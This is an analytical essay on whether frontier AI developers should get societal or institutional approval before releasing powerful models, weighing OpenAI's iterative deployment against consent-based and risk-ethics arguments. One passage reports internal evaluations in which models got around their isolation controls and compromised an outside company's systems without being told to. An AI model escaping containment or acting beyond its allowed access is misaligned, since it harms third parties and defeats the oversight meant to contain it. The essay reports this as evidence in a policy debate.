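# Should developers of powerful AI seek societal agreement before release, or release first and let society respond?

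## What does it mean to seek agreement first, and what does it mean to release first?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. After training a model, the company decides whether to release it, which means making it available to people outside the company. Release affects many people besides those who sign up to use the model. For example, a model that can draft a business letter can also draft a phishing email, and the person who opens that email had no part in the decision to release the model.

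One view is that a developer should seek agreement first, holding a powerful model back until the public, or some institution entitled to speak for it, agrees to its release. The other is that a developer should release the model without such agreement and let society respond through criticism, regulation or lawsuits. Much of the disagreement arises because "release", "agreement" and "response" can each mean several different things.

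### What a developer decides at release

A developer releasing an AI system decides who gets access, how they get it, which safeguards apply, and how long to watch one group of users before admitting the next. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these choices on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their misuse is harder to prevent. Four forms of access matter most to the question of agreement.

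| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff, for the company's own work | Everything; outsiders may not know that the model exists |
| Limited release | Outsiders whom the company picks, such as defenders of critical infrastructure | Refuse applicants, watch use, withdraw access |
| General release | Anyone who signs up or pays, usually through a hosted service | Watch use, add filters, switch the service off |
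| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced | Very little, since nobody can recall the copies |

A rule requiring societal agreement before release would still let a company use an unreleased model on its own projects, because internal deployment does not count as release.

The other forms of release do not always stay separate. Solaiman treats who gets access to a model and how they get it as separate decisions, but warns that restricting a downloadable model to chosen people is unreliable because researchers share files. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

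In a staged release, the developer moves through the scale in steps, by model size or by group of users, and pauses after each step to observe. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years.

Developers still describe their releases as staged, but the pauses between stages have shrunk. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a 2025 survey by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), OpenAI described a "staged rollout" of its o-series models to early testers, then ChatGPT Pro and Team subscribers, then business, education and cheaper plans. Enterprise and education customers got o3-pro one week after the first subscribers. In CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google said a release may go from internal testing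 to trusted outside testers to a small portion of its users, with further phases by country and language. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in September 2026 and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". A pause of days can expose faults and give a few defenders a head start, but it is far too short for a legislature or the public to form a view.

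Stage labels such as "preview" also affect what outsiders learn about a model. When critics called Google's six-page safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro thin, Google said it would publish a fuller technical report once the final version was fully available, according to Fortune. Outsiders could already use a preview, so it was a release for the purposes of this report.

### The two positions

The case for seeking agreement first is based on who bears the risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how the benefits of innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. A company that decides alone can see the gains more easily than the harms, and it keeps a large share of the gains. If a model is so powerful that people can't avoid its effects by declining to use it, releasing it is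 a choice made for everyone. A private company has no special standing to make that choice, even if it sincerely believes the model will do good.

Defenders of releasing first reply that, before release, the public can agree only to a description of the model, most likely one the developer wrote. Solaiman observes that uses and misuses of generative systems keep emerging after people have access to them. Holding back is not neutral either, because it leaves the model's power with the few people who already have it while everyone else deliberates. Solaiman lists avoiding this concentration of power among the most prominent arguments for giving access. On this view, it is better to release models while they are still weak enough for society to survive the mistakes, and to correct course along the way.

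The two sides disagree about whether a developer needs anyone else's approval before releasing a model. Both can accept thorough testing before release, and someone who favours releasing first can even want strict regulation, as long as it comes after experience with released models.

### What releasing first is supposed to achieve

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" to mean releasing successive models early so that the company can learn and society can adapt. Others add that release will push institutions to act. Each of these three aims requires something different to succeed.

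To learn about a model, a developer needs varied users and a way to watch what they do, and it must be ready to change the model afterwards. It may not need the whole public for this. Before launching its model o3, OpenAI gave early versions to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to Apollo Research, which tests for deception, and to government institutes in the United States and Britain. Google's outside testers could turn its safety filters down or off. A developer that defends general release by what it will learn should explain what chosen testers would have missed. Sometimes it will have a good explanation, because some failures are so rare that they appear only across millions of conversations.

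Adaptation means that people change their own conduct. For example, a teacher sets different essays, a bank patches its software, or a viewer learns to doubt a video. Testers cannot do this for everyone else, so developers who want adaptation have reason to give wide access, or to give defenders early access when the danger is specific enough to identify them. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) gives this as the reason for starting with businesses, which could address vulnerabilities. Adaptation takes time, so it helps only if serious harm comes well after people first encounter the model. It also makes a model harder to withdraw, because people who have built their work around it will fight a rule that takes it away.

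The aim of making institutions act concerns the developer's conduct. Criticism can embarrass a company into fixing a problem, regulation can bind it, and a lawsuit can make it pay for harm already done. All of these need evidence that outsiders can see, and a general release does not produce such evidence by itself, because the company that hosts the model holds the records of its use. A release can therefore teach the developer a great deal while leaving legislators with little beyond press reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure and found them most opaque about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effect. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may come from changes to the indicators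 and the set of companies between the two editions.

### What would count as agreeing

People often use "agreement" to mean consultation, approval or consensus, which differ in what happens when someone says no. In a consultation, the developer asks people what they think but may release anyway. Approval gives a body with authority, such as a regulator, the power to refuse. Consensus requires everyone affected to accept, so any one of them can veto the release.

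Consultation alone therefore falls short of societal agreement. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report a long-standing complaint that public engagement with science stays marginal while the people in charge make the key commitments elsewhere, often earlier. Outside testing has a similar limit. Government institutes tested o3, but OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group determined that the model did not reach the company's "High" risk threshold.

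Requiring unanimous agreement before release amounts to a ban, because among millions of affected people somebody will always refuse. That objection does not apply to requiring approval from an accountable institution. Consultation is not enough to show agreement, since a developer can list the people it consulted without showing that any of them agreed.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Both positions face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify a change or to choose the right one. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", in the words that Genus and Stirling quote.

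The motor car is an example. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) attributed hostility to cars chiefly to dust. A Royal Commission found that dust was beyond doubt a nuisance, and Hansard (1908), the record of the British Parliament, shows a member of the House of Lords going through the Commission's remedies, which were to alter the cars, treat the roads or regulate speed. A British vote on the car in those years would have been largely about dust. Exhaust became the main complaint only later, when millions of dirty cars were already on the road and drivers, manufacturers and suburbs depended on them.

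Releasing first addresses the knowledge side of the dilemma, since only widespread daily use could reveal how cars would affect a nation's air. Seeking agreement first addresses the control side, since Parliament could easily have steered the young car industry in 1905 if it had known which direction to choose. Early release risks leaving society unable to act later, while prior agreement risks making decisions with too little knowledge.

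Either approach can work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that controls on pollution, including pollution from cars, eventually caught up, and that regulators can often foresee the harm from a new product when it arises in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant. However, the article counts the late clean-ups as successes only if the environment suffered no sudden collapse or irreversible loss in the meantime.

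The same article finds that control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm was newly identified, where the risk depended on how people reacted to the innovation, and where the technology was a diffuse and ill-defined set of capabilities. A general-purpose AI model closely fits the last description. Yet some of its dangers are of a familiar kind, and a developer can find them before release. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could, with the right tools and access, discover unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI learned this without a general release. Not knowing the harms in advance is a better reason for early release when the concern is something like how chatbots will affect friendship.

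Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct. Genus and Stirling list some of his methods, including keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. A hosted service fits his advice better than published weights because the developer can change it or shut it down. But published weights serve another of his purposes by sparing users from depending on a single supplier.

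### Who decides today

At present, the company developing an AI system decides how to release it. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that organisations developing generative systems largely made this decision themselves, and that no standards body existed to define responsible release. Two years later, Wan and colleagues still described companies as making the core decisions about the technology.

The companies decide whether to release a model under safety policies they wrote. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as the company described it in 2025, tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets thresholds for each and relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to determine whether a model has crossed one. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, sets warning thresholds well below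 those levels, and allows for a hold on deployment until the safeguards are adequate. Such policies can stop a release, but the company that sets the thresholds also judges whether a model has crossed them and whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI found that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, strengthened the protections, and released it. Neither company describes a step that requires agreement from the public or anyone acting for it.

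The law sets some limits on this discretion. Wan and colleagues list the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act among the rules governments have enacted for such models. A government can also refuse to use a model itself. According to Semafor, the Pentagon has banned Mythos, which Anthropic released only on restricted terms, and affirmed the ban on the day Astra came out.

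## Why release before society has agreed?

OpenAI has published the fullest defence of releasing first, and has revised it several times. The company started close to the opposite position, and its first famous release decision, in 2019, was to hold a model back.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

GPT-2 was a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into gibberish. AI researchers at the time expected one another to publish their code and trained models promptly, so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI instead cited the danger of misuse, let a few news outlets try a demonstration version, and published the model in steps over the following months. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) recounts that many academics called the danger overblown and that some critics suspected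 a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

OpenAI could not decide alone how long to delay the full release of GPT-2. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, covers an undergraduate's reproduction of the model, its eventual replication, and the free computing power available to replicate it. The thesis draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. According to Shevlane, staged release depends on coordination within the field. Once someone else publishes a comparable model, the first developer can no longer protect anyone by waiting.

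OpenAI handled the successor, GPT-3, differently, giving researchers and developers access through a platform it ran itself. Shevlane considers one of the platform's strengths to be that it let OpenAI make adjustments later.

By 2023 the practice had become a doctrine, which OpenAI set out in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one, because people and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and write regulation, all "while the stakes are relatively low". It wanted to avoid a situation in which humanity has only one chance to get things right.

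OpenAI wanted society to agree on very wide bounds for how people may use AI, and hoped the world's institutions would eventually settle those bounds. It also called for public consultation on major decisions and considered independent audits before new releases important. But it did not make release conditional on anyone's consent. Under its plan, agreement about use would develop from people's experience with models that had already been released.

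Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ross Andersen of The Atlantic in July 2023 that the company could have kept building in private for another five years. It would then have had something astonishing, he said, but the public could not have prepared for the shock. Andersen described ChatGPT as a way of "serving notice", an apt phrase because serving notice on people does not involve asking their permission.

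### The quarrel over GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it changed its approach because its expectations changed. It used to think that AGI would arrive in one jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. Developers who expect such a jump can only practise for it, by treating weak systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, which means that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

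Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, rejects this history. He wrote that OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, that many security experts thanked the company for its caution, and that none of this caution came from expecting a sudden jump. The record supports his account of the method, and publishing a model in stages is already a way of learning from its release.

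The wording of OpenAI's passage also seems to have shifted. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The text on OpenAI's site calls it "outsized" and adds that the company "initially" withheld the model. The new wording is milder and closer to what happened, though the passage still includes the story of a jump that never came.

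Brundage cares about the history because it affects the burden of proof. He thinks the post treats concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and the company otherwise keeps releasing models. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but one harmless model can't show that caution was a mistake, so it is weak support for such a rule. Suppose that a delay loses society one unit of benefit and prevents a harm of a hundred units. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the harm is above one in a hundred, and a developer who delays when the chance is only slightly higher than that will look overcautious about ninety-nine times out of a hundred.

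### Learning what tests miss

OpenAI's main argument for early release is that some harms become apparent only through use, so it is better to find them while models are too weak to do much damage. To support the first point, it observed in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. He called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Even if every premise of the argument for gradual rollouts is true, it shows only that somebody has to be exposed to the model first, not that this should be the general public or that the developer is entitled to choose who it is.

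The argument also depends on lessons from one model carrying over to the next. OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this describes OpenAI, whose new systems may differ a great deal from its old ones.

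Developers sometimes discover serious dangers before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. Because this harmed an outside company without any release, it also shows that holding a model back does not guarantee outsiders' safety.

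Leicht, in *Locked Down*, calls it dishonest to conclude from such incidents that wide access is safer than keeping models in laboratories. Only a few safety-conscious institutions yet have models above a certain level of danger, so the first alarming results come from them. Nobody has yet made such models widely available, so the lack of visible harm from doing so is weak evidence that it is safe.

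### Forming a view by using the thing

Altman's remark about building in private depends on the claim that people form useful opinions only about things they have used. If that is right, informed agreement could come only after release. The claim has some merit, since few people in 2021 could have said what they wanted from a chatbot.

But by using a model, people learn only about the capabilities they use. A student who gets help with algebra learns that the model explains algebra well and is sometimes wrong, but not whether it helps a stranger write malware. Use also changes the people judging the model, who may by then depend on it for their work.

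OpenAI's *Beyond The Bubble Debate* (2026) calls growing usage the strongest signal that AI is more than a novelty, and puts the number of ChatGPT users at about a billion. This is good evidence that people find ChatGPT useful, but much weaker evidence that they, or the people around them, would have agreed to its release. It can't show agreement to the release of a stronger model that none of them has tried.

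### Giving institutions something to act on

A related argument is that legislators respond to what they can see. They have no reason to hold hearings about a model that is still inside a laboratory, and voters do not ask about it. Release makes the technology visible, which creates pressure that leads to rules. Politicians certainly paid more attention to AI after ChatGPT appeared.

Attention can still fail to produce a useful response. RAND, an American policy research institute, judges in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) that the existing wait-and-see approach to AI has failed to strengthen society or its institutions. Shevlane worried that developers would spread a technology and its main questions would be settled in practice before the state stepped in. If institutions act only after visible harm, as the argument for early release holds, then the argument depends on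 some harm happening. Its defenders can accept that only if they expect the early harms to be small.

### Many small shocks or one large one

OpenAI's case for releasing first centres on the expectation that powerful AI is coming in any event. The company also believes that society can absorb only so much change at a time. It therefore argues that developers should release each model as it is ready, so that society has time to adjust between small changes instead of facing a single large one.

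Road safety is an encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that road deaths began to fall from around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, airbags, enforced speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving all helped. Nobody could have designed all of that before the first car was sold. But the fall came only after decades of deaths, and society was adapting to a fairly stable technology, since a car of 1960 was still recognisably the same sort of machine as a car of 1930.

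Gradual release helps society adapt only if each model prepares it for the next, and AI may not progress that way. If capability jumps between two releases, the earlier model gives no useful practice for the later one. The gradualist argument also fails if capability climbs smoothly but too fast. If a developer releases a new model every four months and a legislature needs two years to study a model and pass a rule about it, the rule will arrive six models late. Cutting each step in half makes each shock smaller, but if the steps then come twice as often, the legislature is just as far behind. Only slower progress or quicker institutions would help. Research into social effects falls behind in the same way.

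OpenAI's own forecast complicates its argument for releasing AI in small steps. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that even if the transition to AGI starts slowly, it expected the final stages to go pretty quickly, and that slowing down at critical moments may be important to give society time to adapt. Early releases can still build experience before those final stages, but OpenAI did not promise that the steps would stay small.

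Some people have separate reasons to expect AI to take a slower course. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative but still normal technologies. If AI spreads the way those did, releasing first looks far safer. The whole argument depends on this forecast about speed, which neither GPT-2 nor any other early release can settle.

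Gradual release prepares the public only if the released models are close to the best ones that exist. If a company steadily releases modest products while its internal models are well ahead of them, the public will adapt only to those products, and a sudden release of the stronger model would still come as a shock.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a different argument about adaptation. She uses the term "adaptation buffers" for the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point at which it becomes widely accessible. According to the episode notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she argues that society needs this time to build resilience against misuse. On her view, people can start to adapt once they know what is coming, and wide access may shorten the time they have.

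People also adapt at different speeds. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* observes that many large companies can spend heavily on cybersecurity, while other important organisations have fewer resources and will find it much harder to protect themselves. A step that a bank handles easily can seriously disrupt a county hospital, so a developer that judges the size of a step by its effect on the best-prepared users will underestimate it.

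### What waiting costs

Delaying release also harms people, though they are harder to identify. People use ChatGPT to understand a diagnosis, translate a letter or start a business, and each month of delay keeps that kind of help from someone who could have used it. If society never agrees, that loss continues indefinitely. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AGI's potential benefits are so great that it thought stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable.

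The objection that institutional judgement takes forever has much less force against a review with a deadline, and OpenAI can hardly make it now that it is asking for such a review. OpenAI wrote in *Keeping America out in front on AI* (2026) that the companies building the most advanced models should not be the only ones to govern them, and that democratic institutions should have a "meaningful role" in how the models are deployed. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a United States government body, to be central to a process with set criteria and timelines.

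How much this concedes depends on whether the reviewers could block a release. If they could only advise, the developer would still be releasing without agreement. The newsletter presents review as a route to timely deployment and warns against an "unpredictable bottleneck", but it does not specify what happens to a model that does badly.

### Permissionless innovation and the case against licensing

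The general argument is best known as "permissionless innovation", from the 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* by Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst. He argues that experiments with new technologies should be legal by default. Anyone who wants to stop one must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society can deal with other problems if they arise. Thierer openly defends the burden of proof that Brundage fears OpenAI has adopted without saying so.

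The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* argues for leaving such choices to the market because public policy can give only one answer to a question, whereas markets and civil society let individuals and communities each decide for themselves. This argument is persuasive for choosing a word processor, but less so for releasing a model whose misuse harms people who never bought it.

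Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, reaches a similar conclusion from a fear of concentrated power. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, attacks proposals to license the development of frontier models. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never serve a harmful use.
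2. A regulator that insists on safe models must therefore keep the public away from the models themselves and allow only narrow, controlled services.
3. People inside the licensed companies keep full access, which is far more powerful, and can use it to build the next model faster.
4. Everyone else who wants power will try to train, buy or steal a full model.
5. Licensing thus produces an extreme imbalance of power without stopping the spread it was meant to stop.

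He would regulate uses instead. A hospital that connects a model to patient care would face scrutiny, operators would have to disclose when they link AI to sensitive infrastructure, and anyone who misused a model would be liable. He also wants powerful models to be open so that the many people who mean well can study threats and build defences.

Howard's argument is partly a criticism of OpenAI's kind of release. A hosted service reaches a billion people, but one company keeps the full model. This kind of general release therefore spreads much less power than publishing the weights does, which weakens the case for it among people who favour early release because it spreads power.

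Howard's case has two weaknesses. He writes that a model cannot cause harm without being used, so developing one cannot be a harmful activity. But the Hugging Face incident happened during an internal evaluation. If running a test counts as use, then regulating use means regulating what happens inside the laboratory, which Howard did not want. If it does not count, his claim is false. He also warns that bad regulation may be impossible to undo and urges society to keep its options open, but nobody can recall published weights, whereas a legislature can at least repeal a licensing law.

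Howard also thought there was time, citing a 2023 estimate that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. Two years later, OpenAI wrote that it expected AGI's transformative impact to begin within a few years. If OpenAI's forecast is right, there is less reason for Howard's patience, but his worry about a handful of companies becomes more pressing. He still opposes leaving developers to themselves, and asks for consultation with experts in many fields and cooperation with the people the technology affects.

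### The developer's interest

OpenAI earns money from releases, so it profits from the policy it recommends. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told Nolan that the 2025 post felt like marketing and was an excuse to release products before making sure they were all right. The company also has a professional interest in persuading governments. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* recounts how Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, earlier guided Silicon Valley's rise as a lobbying force.

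In 2023 OpenAI said that its nonprofit could override commercial interests and that its cap on shareholders' returns limited the temptation to deploy something catastrophic, but it has since removed the cap.

The arguments above can be right even though OpenAI gains from them, so the sensible response is to ask what evidence would lead the company to stop. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the upsides. Its examples of downsides were empowering malicious actors, causing social and economic disruption, and speeding up an unsafe race. In 2025 it said that in such a case it might, for example, limit a model to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

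Neither document specifies a measurement that would show the balance had shifted. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework cover part of the first danger, but not social disruption or racing. OpenAI judges those two itself, although engineers have no obvious advantage over anyone else in deciding how much disruption a society should accept.

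## Why should people exposed to the risk agree first?

If engineers have no special skill in deciding how much disruption a society should accept, the people who will live with the disruption have a better claim to decide. A developer that releases a powerful model exposes strangers to possible harm, some of whom will gain nothing from the model. Most people think such exposure can be wrong even when no one is hurt. For example, someone who fires a rifle across a public footpath wrongs the walkers even if the bullet misses them.

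In a podcast quoted by Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of technology companies, claims that the heads of the top AI laboratories put the chance of utopia at 80% and the chance of human extinction at 20%, and that they are willing to take that bet for eight billion people without asking them. The figures are Harris's account of what other people believe, but his complaint does not depend on them. People who agreed on the odds could still disagree about whether to take the bet. Someone dying of an untreatable cancer might take it, and a healthy parent of young children might refuse. A developer can't settle that disagreement with a better forecast, because the two have different things to lose.

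How much their refusal matters depends partly on how one weighs risks against benefits. Conventional risk analysis adds up everyone's expected gains and subtracts everyone's expected losses. Suppose a newly released model gives each of its 900 users a benefit of 10 units, but fraudsters use it to target 100 other people, who each lose 20 units. The gains total 9,000 units and the losses 2,000, so the analyst approves the release. Ethics committees in clinical medicine apply a stricter test, which requires each patient's expected benefit to outweigh that patient's own risk. The release fails this test because the people targeted bear the losses while the users get the gains.

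Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher of science, thinks AI companies should meet a medical standard by first testing their products on informed volunteers in a controlled setting and carrying the burden of proving them safe. In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, he imagines a drug company promising the "gradual iterative deployment" of a drug with known safety problems, and says no one would take the promise seriously.

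The comparison with drugs doesn't fully support Mizrahi's conclusion. A volunteer can accept a risk to herself, but she can't accept it for someone who later receives a phishing email. Medicine also doesn't ask the whole public to consent to a new drug. A regulator decides after the trials whether to approve it, and each patient then chooses whether to take it. Patients can avoid a drug's side effects by declining it, but people who don't use a chatbot can still fall for a scam that somebody else wrote with it.

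### Does using a model amount to consent?

ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and some people argue that these users consented by using it. The journalist Sigal Samuel, in *Objection 1* (2024), replies that consent normally means informed consent, and that much of the public doesn't know the downsides of these systems, such as an energy demand so large, she says, that Google and Microsoft are going back on their climate pledges. She adds that people often use a technology because they fear falling behind at work without it, as she does with the social network X. Even someone who happily uses a chatbot to draft a grocery list has not agreed to the building of AGI.

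People learn English or buy cars under similar pressure, and we don't usually consider those choices void. AI is different because the release itself can create the pressure. A translator who managed well without a chatbot may need one once her competitors have it, so her subscription is poor evidence that she welcomed the release. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) makes a similar complaint about people who board the "AI train" for fear of being left behind, with little idea where it is going.

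A user's consent covers only that user, so a developer that wants wider agreement has to ask for it. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, convened around 1,000 Americans to help update the constitution that guides the behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's model. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* therefore goes too far in saying that OpenAI and Anthropic have never solicited people's opinions, though the exercise doesn't contradict its other claim, that the companies have never asked people whether they want chatbots. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* dismisses the exercise as little more than market research, since the company chooses what to do with the answers and asks how people would adjust the technology, never whether it should exist. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that society must have a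 say in how AI "is used". A say over use is worth having, but it leaves the decision to release with the developer.

A developer might answer that the public knows too little to be asked anything more. Samuel accepts that most people don't understand the details of AI, but she thinks they can still judge whether the government should enforce safety standards before a catastrophe or punish companies after one. This seems right, since a patient can decide whether an operation is worth the risk without knowing how the anaesthetic works. But the patient needs an honest estimate of the risk from somebody who knows it, and nobody may know the risk of a new model.

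### If everyone may refuse, almost nothing is permitted

Nearly everything people do puts someone else at some risk, including driving to work, cooking on gas in a block of flats, and going out with a cold. If everyone at risk had to agree first, nobody could do any of these things. Similarly, a consent rule strict enough to stop the release of a dangerous AI model would also stop the release of a spelling checker. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and it is the most serious objection to the argument from consent.

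One possible fix is to let people refuse only risks above a certain probability. According to *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a limit, and it is implausible to set one without considering the activity's benefits. The limit would also have to depend on the size of the possible harm. People routinely take a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but the same chance of killing all eight billion has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) gives the example of a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If someone else then points it at the man's head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. He has learned nothing new about the gun, but he now has reason to take seriously a remote possibility that he could ignore before.

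Another repair allows people to impose risks on others but makes them pay compensation whenever they do. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both repairs. It concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

Compensating people for actual harm is also difficult, because somebody has to identify the victims. Hansson imagines a chemical that reaches 1,000 people and raises their rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 of them get the disease, but about 10 of those would have got it anyway, and no one can tell which five the chemical harmed. If it instead raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, there are again five extra victims, but the increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, so nobody can even show that the chemical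 did harm. A model that makes fraud slightly easier would have victims of this kind, because a bank can't tell which of its defrauded customers would have recognised a clumsier email as a scam.

A more recent paper, *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024), tries to save the right by changing the idea of risk instead. It separates risk as probability from risk as normalcy. On the second idea, roughly, an action is risky if it could lead to harm without anything happening that needs a special explanation. Driving a well-kept car wrongs nobody, because its brakes fail only if something unusual happens. But a criminal can use a good writing tool to write a good scam without anything unusual happening. This idea matches ordinary judgement better than a numerical limit does, though it is harder to apply to a new kind of model, because nobody yet knows what normally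 happens when millions of people have it.

Refusing a release can also hurt people who had no say in the refusal. A defender of consent can reply that strangers have a right not to be harmed but no comparable right to a new product. That reply is fairly good when the product helps people write letters, but it is bad when a model could find security flaws in a hospital's software before criminals do, because a single veto would leave thousands of patients exposed to a danger they didn't choose either.

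### A fair share of the benefits

Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that stands unless there is a good enough reason to override it. He thinks others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk.

Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but in return they all get to travel, and even people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Drivers don't have to ask each pedestrian for permission, so a right not to be exposed to risk wouldn't bring traffic to a halt. Villagers could still invoke that right against a rich man who raced his friends through their village every night, because the racing does nothing for them.

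A general release does better on this test if the people it endangers can afford the model and have some use for it. The comparison with traffic is still too favorable to release, because drivers impose roughly similar risks on each other, while a handful of companies impose the risks of release on everyone and face nothing comparable in return. The advantage must also reach the particular person at risk. A clerk who loses her job to a model may be glad that it speeds up cancer research, but that doesn't replace her income. If a tax on the developer's profits paid for her retraining, the release would come closer to passing the test. No such arrangement could make up for extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from it.

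Hansson's test alone doesn't require anyone to ask the clerk, because a system can work to her advantage without her vote. But somebody has to judge whether the system does, and the developer is a poor choice because it profits when the answer is yes.

### Release as an experiment on society

Many philosophers and engineers have described new technologies as experiments on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when there is too little experience of operating it for anyone to straightforwardly assess its risks and benefits. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental, but a bridge of a known design is not.

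Van de Poel rejects individual informed consent for these experiments. It would give every affected person a veto, however large the benefit to society, and the information people need to consent may not exist yet. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger had proposed that a representative group consent on behalf of people like its members. Van de Poel objects that they left it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity may again be too strict, and he doubts that agreement by a majority is still informed consent.

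He started instead from three codes of research ethics: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule. He sorted their articles under four principles of bioethics and adapted the resulting rules to technology, which produced 16 conditions.

| Principle | What a responsible experiment needs |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility without lock-in; no damage to resilience |
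| Do good | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; a clear division of responsibilities |
| Respect autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; subjects' influence over the experiment; freedom to withdraw |
| Justice | Protection or special benefit for vulnerable people; a fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

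Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by a democratic body. A majority could still sacrifice a few people for everyone else's good, so he relies on people's ability to influence the process and withdraw from it, along with the conditions of justice, to protect those few.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra meets some of these conditions. The company tested the model first, strengthened its safeguards, and can monitor the hosted service and switch it off. It was also reasonable to expect benefits, at least for the businesses with early access.

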